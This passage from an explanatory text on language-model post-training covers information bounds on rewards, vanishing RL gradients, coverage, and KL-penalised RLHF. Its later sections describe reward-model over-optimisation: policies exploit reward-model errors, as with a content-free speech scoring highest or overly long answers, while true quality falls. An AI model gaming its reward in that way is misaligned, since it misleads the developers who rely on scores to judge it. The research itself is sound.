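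Totals for real training runs show the same gap. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* counts one bit for each answer in two runs of reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning. The first was the lab's own, on about 10,000 problems from the MATH benchmark with 32 answers to each. The second trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, on 5.3 million answers. The table compares these totals with the preference data for InstructGPT and Olmo 3, and with Olmo 3's pretraining text at Ord's 3 bits per token.

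| Training data | Calculation | Most it could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, preference pairs | 200,000 pairs × 1 bit | 25 kilobytes |
| MATH, reinforcement learning | 320,000 answers × 1 bit | 40 kilobytes |
| InstructGPT, rankings | 33,000 rankings × 18.5 bits | 76 kilobytes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 5.3 million answers × 1 bit | 660 kilobytes |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens × 3 bits | 2 terabytes |

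The last row overstates what pretraining teaches, because many of those bits are unpredictable detail, such as the exact wording of a web comment. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) separate this randomness from the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, which they call epiplexity. A configuration file full of random passwords contains a lot of information in the ordinary sense but almost no epiplexity. The area between the training loss curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, and the loss that remains at the end is noise for that model.

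The model's capacity also limits how much it can learn. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters can store about 115 billion bits, less than 1% of the 16.5 trillion in the last row. Ord checks his figure of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4, but he counts about 30 bits of storage for each parameter. At the measured capacity, GPT-4 could store only roughly 0.4 bits per token. The gap between pretraining and preference labels remains large, since 115 billion bits is still more than half a million times the ceiling for Olmo 3's preference pairs.

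### Why a few bits can be enough

If rewards provide so little information, it is surprising that they work so well. Reinforcement learning can often improve a strong language model noticeably within a few tens of updates, while the same number of pretraining updates would achieve almost nothing. The obvious reply to the bit-counting argument is that a reward's bits concern the task the developers care about, whereas most bits in pretraining text concern something else.

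Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give a version of this reply in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. When a model writes $k$ answers to a prompt and a program marks each one right or wrong, the marks provide at most $k$ bits. The text of the answers adds no useful information, because the model wrote it. But whatever makes an answer succeed tends to occur in the answers marked right, while irrelevant features, such as a choice between synonyms, occur equally often in right and wrong answers and so cancel out over many samples. SFT has no rewards to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, so the model has to learn the whole worked solution.

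In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained on 7,500 school mathematics problems. It wrote four answers to each problem and went through the set three times, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 95%. SFT needed to change 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters to reach the same performance. That supports the idea that a model has more irrelevant material to absorb in SFT, but the solutions used for SFT did not come from the model itself, which may account for part of the difference. Morris and colleagues also note that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems, in which case the model had less left to learn from the rewards.

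A simple calculation shows why prior knowledge makes such a difference. Suppose a pretrained model can follow any of a million rules about how to answer, one of which is "use short words for small children". Picking out one rule from a million takes about 20 bits. At 0.36 bits per preference label, 55 labels could in principle be enough, and a billion rules would need only about 83. Real training is much less efficient, but the number of labels needed grows slowly as the number of rules rises, provided the right rule is already among them.

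InstructGPT's behaviour outside its fine-tuning data is consistent with this account. More than 96% of that data was in English, yet Ouyang and colleagues found that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. It could also summarise code and answer questions about it, although such instructions were rare in the data. GPT-3 could already do these things with more careful prompting. The examples are qualitative, and the SFT demonstrations may have contributed as much as the preference labels. Still, 76 kilobytes would not hold much of another language, so the ability to use it must have come from pretraining.

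But aiming the bits well does not help when the model needs a great many of them. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters can store about 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. At 0.36 bits per preference label, providing that much would take 39 billion comparisons, or about 1.6 million years of full-time work at five minutes each. The real figure would be higher, because a model that started from nothing would produce strings of random tokens, and labellers would have no reason to prefer one string to another. Preference labels therefore cannot practically teach a model language and general knowledge from scratch, even if every bit they provide is useful.

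Ord accepts that the value of information depends on what it is about, and that scoring partial success could provide more than one bit per attempt. He guesses that the shortage of bits limits the breadth of what a model learns from reinforcement learning more than the depth. A model can become extremely good at the tasks it trains on, as programs did at Go, without the improvement spreading to other subjects as it did in pretraining. Bit counts alone cannot settle whether he is right, because they measure the quantity of information, not how widely it applies.

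### What the ceiling leaves out

The ceiling applies to the information in the labels. A model can learn more than that during preference training, because it also gets information from other sources.

One of these is the reward model, which brings knowledge from its own pretraining. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model could already distinguish a children's story from an encyclopedia entry before it was trained on any preference labels. The labels only had to teach it which of the differences it could already detect mattered to people. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, reward models trained on four of the groups predicted the choices of the fifth 69.6% of the time. They predicted the choices of labellers in the training groups 72.4% of the time, about as often as one labeller agreed with another. A predictor that always picked the majority's choice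 would have been right about 84% of the time, under the same assumptions as before. The labels had therefore taught the reward models to predict, though imperfectly, the choices of people whose labels they had not been trained on.

Once trained, a reward model can score any number of new answers, as it did for 31,000 unlabelled prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage. In classical information theory, this scoring adds no information, because processing data cannot increase the information in it. Finzi and colleagues object that the classical theory assumes unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself. The rules of Go fit on a page and, in the classical sense, determine the best move in every position, but finding those moves takes an enormous amount of computation. Scoring new answers may help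 a policy in a similar way, by working out the consequences of what the reward model has already learned. The policy also learns the consequences of the reward model's mistakes.

The policy can also learn from the answers themselves if another model wrote them. When the policy wrote both answers in a pair, it already assigns high probability to most of the text. When a stronger model wrote the preferred one, the text may contain facts or methods that the policy would rarely produce, and with DPO the policy learns them partly by imitation. Even at one bit per token, a 500-token preferred answer could provide 500 bits, compared with at most one from the label.

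Olmo 3's pairs of strong and weak answers are an extreme case, because anyone who knew which model wrote each answer could have predicted every label, so the labels added no further information. Anything Olmo 3 learned from the 200,000 pairs came from the difference between the two texts in each pair, and the 25-kilobyte ceiling does not measure how much it learned that way.

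## Why learning from rewards needs a model that sometimes succeeds

A pass-or-fail reward provides almost no information when the model nearly always fails. The training update is limited in the same way, because rewards change the model's parameters only when some answers score higher than others.

### One update, step by step

Reinforcement learning raises the policy's expected reward. For one prompt $x$, this is the reward of every possible answer, weighted by the answer's probability:

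$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Nobody can list every answer. But $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, so the gradient is also an average over answers that the policy writes itself, and training can estimate it by sampling:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The baseline $b$ is usually the policy's average reward on the prompt. Subtracting it from the reward $r$ gives the advantage, $r - b$, and makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average.

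Suppose the prompt is "417 × 68 =", and a program gives a reward of 1 for 28,356 and 0 for anything else. The policy writes eight answers, and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives an advantage of 0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. For each answer, the update moves the parameters in the direction that makes it more likely if it is right, and in the opposite direction if it is wrong, by an amount proportional to the size of the advantage. This makes 28,356 slightly more likely.

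If all eight answers are wrong, the average is 0, every advantage is 0 and the parameters don't change. The answer 28,346 gets the same reward as 12, even though it was nearly right. The same happens if all eight are right, or if a reward model gives all eight a score of 2.3. PPO estimates the baseline with a separate network, so a uniform batch can still change the parameters slightly, but these changes average out to zero over many samples. The KL penalty doesn't help either, since it only pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

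A policy that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts produces no successes in about one in ten batches of eight attempts. If it succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, more than 99% of such batches contain no success.

When the model rarely succeeds, taking more samples catches more of the successes, but even the exact gradient of the expected reward is small. In the simplest case, the network gives each possible answer a number, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If the right answer has probability $p$, raising its number slightly increases the expected reward at a rate of $p(1-p)$. SFT shows the model the right answer, and its loss falls at a rate of $1-p$. When $p$ is one half, the two rates are 0.25 and 0.5. When $p$ is one in a million, the rate for reinforcement learning is about a millionth, while the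 rate for SFT is almost 1. SFT's gradient is therefore largest when the model is unlikely to give the right answer, where reinforcement learning's gradient is close to zero.

### Vanishing gradients in language models

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a general version of this result. For any prompt, the size of the gradient satisfies

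$$\|\nabla J\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma \cdot \text{STD}(r)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\gamma$ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and $\text{STD}(r)$ is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's own answers. The theorem assumes that rewards lie in a fixed range and that the network produces token probabilities with softmax, as language models do. If the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the bound shrinks by a factor of 100. The average reward does not appear in the bound, so a model whose answers are all equally mediocre is as stuck as one whose answers are all terrible.

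Rescaling the updates does not solve the problem. Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts the size of each step based on the whole batch, so prompts whose answers all score about the same still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 and T5-base, two small pretrained models, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, including NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, many prompts had rewards that were low on average and barely varied. The pretrained models often continued the input instead of doing the task, much as GPT-3 did with the moon-landing prompt. On NarrativeQA, the prompts whose rewards varied most before training tended to show the largest changes in reward under reinforcement learning, with a correlation of 0.48. For SFT, the correlation was 0.05.

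PPO applied directly to the pretrained model reached an average training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs all made this worse. When SFT came first, the reward reached 0.54.

Those failures might have come from unlucky sampling, so the team also built classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They pretrained each network to spread its probability over several labels for every example, then, for some examples, rewarded only a label outside that set. Even with the exact gradient, reinforcement learning made very slow progress on these examples, while SFT quickly reached the maximum reward. In a simplified linear model, the team proved that the time reinforcement learning takes grows at least as fast as $1/\text{STD}^2$, while the time SFT takes grows no faster than $\ln(1/\text{STD})$. Ignoring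 constants, a standard deviation of 0.001 gives 1,000,000 for reinforcement learning and about 7 for SFT.

A small amount of SFT was enough to get reinforcement learning started. With 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual SFT steps, the final reward on NarrativeQA was 96% of the final reward with full SFT. This may partly explain why 13,000 demonstrations were enough to prepare GPT-3 for preference training. But Razin's team did not test large models or rewards learned from human feedback, so the effect could be weaker or stronger in a modern system.

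### The odds for an untrained model

T5-base had at least learned English before it failed at NarrativeQA. A model with random parameters is far worse off. Suppose it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, all equally likely. It writes one given ten-token answer with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10} \approx 10^{-47}$$

Even if a trillion differently worded answers were acceptable, the model would write one of them only about once in $10^{35}$ tries. A computer writing a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have produced only about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

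If a pretrained model gives each of the ten tokens a probability of one half, it writes the answer once in 1,024 tries on average. The pretraining loss measures this improvement, because the loss summed over an answer is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and the average number of tries needed is $e$ raised to that sum. The untrained model has a loss of 10.8 per token, or 108 for ten tokens, and $e^{108}$ is about $10^{47}$. A probability of one half means a loss of 0.69 per token, or 6.9 in total, and $e^{6.9}$ is about 1,000. Lowering the next-token loss on good answers therefore reduces the number of tries exponentially, and pretraining does this before anyone has sampled or scored an answer.

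Preferences don't solve this problem for an untrained model. A comparison produces a winner even when both answers are bad, but the choice is only informative if one answer is better than the other. Asked to explain the moon landing, an untrained model might produce "Kent}} ninth ulse quartz" and "of-- valve Tues , rim", neither of which is a better explanation.

An ideal labeller comparing random ten-token strings with a target answer would notice every correct token in the correct position. Each pair of strings contains 20 tokens, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being correct, so only about one pair in 2,500 contains a correct token. At ten seconds a pair, the labeller would need about seven hours to find one informative comparison, which would concern a single token of a single answer. Real labellers would probably judge by incidental features, such as which string had fewer stray symbols,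 and the policy would learn to avoid stray symbols. A reward model could make finer distinctions, but only because of its own pretraining.

DPO can avoid the search if people or other models write the answers, but the policy then learns partly by imitation.

### Coverage

Coverage is how much probability a model gives to good answers before post-training begins. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define it by comparing the model, $\hat\pi$, with some source of good answers, $\pi$:

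$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \mathbb{P}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the source's answers that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to give than the source is, so a low value means good coverage. If the source tells the rocket story 20% of the time and the model tells it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20, so the model misses the story at $N = 10$ but covers it at $N = 100$.

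The number $N$ corresponds to the number of attempts. Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. For pass-or-fail rewards, Chen and colleagues show that if the number of samples is proportional to $N$, best-of-N falls short of the source's success rate by an amount of the same order as $\text{Cov}_N$. They therefore describe good coverage as necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work. However, the definition of coverage compares the probabilities of whole texts, and coverage in that sense is not always necessary, because a model may reach the right answer without ever reproducing the source's reasoning. Chen and colleagues accept that covering the final answers is enough where only the final answer matters.

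Their main theorem is that next-token training produces a model with good coverage of the text it learned from. This happens because the loss is logarithmic. If a model gives a text a thousandth of the probability that the true source gives it, the model's loss on that text is higher than the source's by $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9. A model that did this for many texts would have a much higher total loss than the best available model, so training would not select it.

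A model can have good coverage even when KL divergence, the usual measure of its error, is infinite. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of a rare type and the training set has 100 examples. There is a 90% chance that the set contains no answer of that type, in which case the best-fitting model gives the type a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the source to the model is then infinite, but the model misses only 0.1% of the source's answers. KL divergence can also grow with the length of the text, whereas the theorem's bound on coverage does not depend directly on length. The bound improves with more training examples and with a larger budget $N$.

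The theorem assumes that some parameters reproduce the source exactly, that training finds the parameters with the lowest loss, and that the examples are independent pairs of prompts and answers. For the result to apply to a later task, the task's prompts must come from the same distribution, and the source must give good answers reasonably often. If only a tenth of the source's answers are right, the error can be ten times the coverage figure for a tenth of the budget. Pretraining on web text meets these conditions only roughly.

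Real training may also fall short of the lowest possible loss. For a simplified kind of language model, Chen and colleagues prove that plain gradient descent can give worse coverage on longer texts, and that normalising the gradients fixes this. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to find paths through graphs. KL divergence improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did. A lower pretraining loss therefore doesn't reliably mean that a model will respond better to post-training.

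### Whether cleverer exploration can replace a good base model

Best-of-N waits for good answers to turn up. Reinforcement learning could in principle look for them more cleverly, and Chen and colleagues say that the minimum it requires of a base model is still unclear. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, approach the question by separating two costs: the number of answers that someone has to score and the number that the model has to generate. Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the best policy and the base model:

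$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximises the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty. A value of 1,000 means that $\pi^*$ is 1,000 times as likely as the base model to give a particular answer. The base model would then need roughly 1,000 attempts to get a high reward by chance.

An algorithm called XPO, which is designed to find informative answers, can learn from a moderate number of scores however poor the base model's coverage is, although nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Simpler methods learn only from the answers the policy happens to produce. One of these, a version of DPO that samples new answers during training, can need as many as $C_{\text{cov}}$ scores.

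Generating answers is a different matter. Foster and colleagues prove that, when rewards span one point and answers have enough distinct features, any algorithm of the kind they consider must generate on the order of

$$\min\left\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)}\right\}$$

answers in the worst case, unless it scores at least an eighth of all possible answers. The proof uses a task with a single hidden good answer. An algorithm can try out parameter settings until one happens to favour that answer, which takes a number of attempts exponential in the number of features. Otherwise it has to sample from the base model until the answer appears.

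The theorem covers policies that reweight the base model's answers using a fixed set of features, which is similar to training only the last layer of a network. It assumes that the best policy has this form and that the algorithm discovers an answer's features only by sampling that answer. Tasks with more helpful structure can be easier. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption, exploring token by token requires good coverage of individual tokens rather than whole answers.

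The paper also gives an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few scores and little computation when coverage is good. It draws many answers from the base model and collects scores mainly for those whose features differ from those of earlier answers. This replaces extra scores with extra computation, but the good answers still have to come from the base model.

The bound has an exponential term because the KL penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the starting model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, no answer can become more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was. For the untrained model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, even the policy that perfectly optimises the RLHF objective would write the ten-token answer only about twice in $10^{43}$ tries.

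### A controlled test

If these arguments are right, reinforcement learning should fail on a task until the model sometimes completes it, even if the model has mastered every step. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each problem was a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G, and a program rewarded the model only if every intermediate string was correct.

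Qu gave three small language models different amounts of supervised training on these operations. He then trained them all with the same 150 updates of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline. The table shows the success rate per attempt on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning. The results after reinforcement learning are averages over three runs.

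| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
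| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The models in the fourth row performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but none of them solved any of the 150 mixed problems in 64 attempts at each. The two Qwen models learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After training on a hundred supervised examples of mixed sequences, they succeeded about 5% of the time, and the same reinforcement learning then raised their success rate to between 31% and 45%.

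Gemma looks like an exception, since it went from no successes to 47.6%. Qu checked the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 1 in 20,000. Very rare successes can therefore be enough for a model to learn from, and a test on new problems can miss them. Qu found this explanation only after seeing the result, so it is weaker support for the theory than a prediction would have been.

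The models in the third row still almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, although they used it correctly inside some longer sequences. Testing the skills separately would have wrongly suggested that these models were not ready for reinforcement learning. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not show that testing skills separately predicts anything beyond what the rate of complete solutions predicts.

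A few hundred supervised examples were enough to produce the first successes without pretraining, because the whole task consists of two simple operations. But an assistant has to answer questions on almost any subject, and no one could write enough demonstrations for an untrained model to succeed occasionally on all of them.

### Learning from scratch in games and simulated robots

Outside language, reinforcement learning has often worked from random parameters. Christiano and colleagues trained agents this way using human preferences, and the first clips their labellers compared came from an untrained policy. With about 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to move almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The team also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected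 in under an hour. A car in the racing game Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play.

An Atari controller has at most 18 combinations of joystick and button, while a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Ten random Atari inputs match a given sequence only about once in 3.6 trillion tries, but a game seldom requires one exact sequence. In Pong, for example, many different movements will return the ball.

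Partial success is also common and easy to see. A robot with random controls lurches about, and a person comparing two clips, each a second or two long, can tell in which one the robot moved further forward. Labellers took three to five seconds per comparison. In Enduro, random play rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives an agent little to learn from. Human labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

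A simulator also makes millions of attempts affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing, less than the $36 that 5,000 labels would cost at the US minimum wage. Labellers can also see the consequences of each action in a simulator, such as a robot falling over, whereas a random token has no visible consequence for them to judge.

Even in these settings, some researchers trained the agent on human demonstrations first. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes how Ibarz and colleagues extended the method in this way in 2018. They also added the demonstrations to the comparisons, assuming that people would always prefer them to the agent's own behaviour.

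AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules and tens of millions of games against itself, starting with random play and using no human judgements. Self-play avoids uniform rewards because one of two equally bad Go players still wins. Each side wins about half the time, which is the success rate at which $p(1-p)$ is largest, and this remains true as the program improves because its opponent improves with it. Even in a terrible game of Go, the winner has surrounded more territory, so its moves contain some evidence about how to play well. If a labeller compared two random strings, each would also win about half the time, but the labeller's choice would contain almost no evidence about how to explain the moon landing.

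## Why the optimised model is kept close to its starting point

If a model already gives good answers sometimes, rewards can make those answers more common. In RLHF, the rewards come from a reward model that only approximates what labellers want, so developers also limit how far the policy moves from its starting point. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, because a policy that only maximises reward can end up repeating a single high-scoring answer.

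### The exact solution

For one prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Both are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

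The denominator on the right does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then equal to

$$-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term does not depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes the same proof and notes that the result was already well known.

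Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, the odds in its favour are multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward, so the optimised model can only give answers that the reference model could already give.

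Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this formula has the form of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility fits the evidence, then rescales the results to sum to one. The reference model is the prior, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the measure of fit to the evidence. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $e^r$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. Two equally inoffensive texts keep the relative odds the reference model gave them, so whatever it learned about grammar or the Moon still shapes the result.

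The size of $\beta$ determines how strongly the evidence counts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong, and as close to accepting the evidence as absolute truth when it is weak. The formula therefore gives only limited support to the idea that preference training refines a model. The optimum always reweights the reference model's answers, but when $\beta$ is 0.1, a three-point lead changes the weighting by a factor of about ten trillion. That can make an answer normal even if the reference model would practically never have given it.

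Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They cite cases in translation, summarisation, story writing and code generation where training for reward alone made outputs less fluent or less varied. They argue that a model's spread of answers matters even in translation, where one best answer may seem enough, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most probable output is often poor.

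Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because it moves the model towards the target distribution $\pi^*$, not because it maximises reward. A method that aims at a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets comparable results, while reinforcement learning without the penalty makes models degenerate. They concede that their account offers little help in choosing $\beta$. It also doesn't explain why reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

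DPO is designed to reach the same solution. Its loss comes from rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$, so it includes $\beta$ and the reference model even though it has no separate penalty. If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and have compared enough answers, the policy that minimises this loss is the $\pi^*$ for the reward that explains their choices.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give only three answers to the moon-landing prompt: the Apollo 11 account, the rocket story, and an excited speech that praises the question but never discusses the Moon. The reference model assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

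With $\beta$ at 1, multiplying each probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.7, 0.813 and 0.020. Dividing by their sum, 1.533, gives probabilities of about 0.46, 0.53 and 0.01. With $\beta$ at 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and about 163,000, and the probabilities become 0.004, 0.09 and 0.91.

Now suppose the reward model's score of 3 was a mistake, and labellers who read the speech would have given it −1. The table compares the reward model's average score with the average labellers would give. The last column is in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms.

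| Policy | Apollo 11 account | Rocket story | Speech | Reward model's average | True average | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.7 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 1.03 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.81 | −0.81 | 6.04 |

At first both averages rise, because most of the probability moves from the Apollo 11 account to the rocket story, which the reward model scored correctly. As $\beta$ shrinks further, most of the probability moves to the speech. The reward model's average nearly triples between the last two rows, while the true average falls well below its starting value, so a developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would miss the decline.

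The penalty works the same way whether a high score is wrong or right. If the third answer had been an excellent explanation that the model rarely gave, setting $\beta$ to 1 would have held it at 1%, and the smaller value would have been the better choice. The right strength for the penalty therefore depends on how far the reward model can be trusted on answers that the reference model rarely gives.

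### Why errors grow with distance

The reward model learned mostly from comparisons of answers near the starting point. Even if labellers had compared 200 pairs of the reference model's answers to this prompt, there would be a 67% chance that none of the pairs included the speech. The reward model would then have to estimate the speech's score from features it shared with other answers. Labellers may have preferred friendly answers for a six-year-old, but the friendly answers they saw also explained the Moon landing, so the data would not show that friendliness alone is worthless.

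Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give length as another example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length even when it no longer helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives policies' exploitation of such errors as the reason for the KL penalty.

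Some loss would occur even if the reward model's errors were random and equally common everywhere. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and choosing high scores selects for both. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and both follow a bell curve, the share of the improvement in score that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

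When errors vary as much as quality does, half of the apparent gain is real. Random errors of this kind make the true improvement smaller than it looks, but they do not cause the fall in quality shown in the last row of the table. Gao's team attribute such declines mainly to answers outside the range the reward model was trained on.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Optimising a reward model until true quality stops improving or gets worse is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically. Asking people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of labellers. They treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the measure of true quality. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and validate smaller reward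 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, and in both cases the gold reward rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

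The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ measures how quickly over-optimisation sets in. Quality peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning, so a larger $b$ brings both peaks closer to the starting point.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there.

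Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so the policy could move further before quality declined. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much new data improved the gold reward substantially, but going over the same data four times did not. A larger policy started with a better score and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

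KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward.

The penalty itself did surprisingly little. Gao's team set it to zero in nearly all their reinforcement learning runs. When they turned it on, the policy earned a higher score from the small reward model at a given KL divergence, but no more gold reward. It affected quality in the same way as stopping training early. They caution that this may depend heavily on their settings, and PPO already limits how much the policy changes at each update. Still, their results suggest that staying close to the starting point protects quality, and that an explicit penalty is only one way to keep the model close.

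Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes is another way to postpone the decline. If developers divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model for each, the fitted curve predicts an extra gain of $b\,d \log k$. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. It assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same across stages and that the distances add up.

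Their experiments also leave out any difference between what labellers choose and what people want. The gold reward model labelled with perfect consistency and came from the same family as the reward models trained on its labels, so real training may go wrong sooner or in other ways.

### How far the data allows the policy to move

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the average gain in quality is at most

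$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2M)\}}$$

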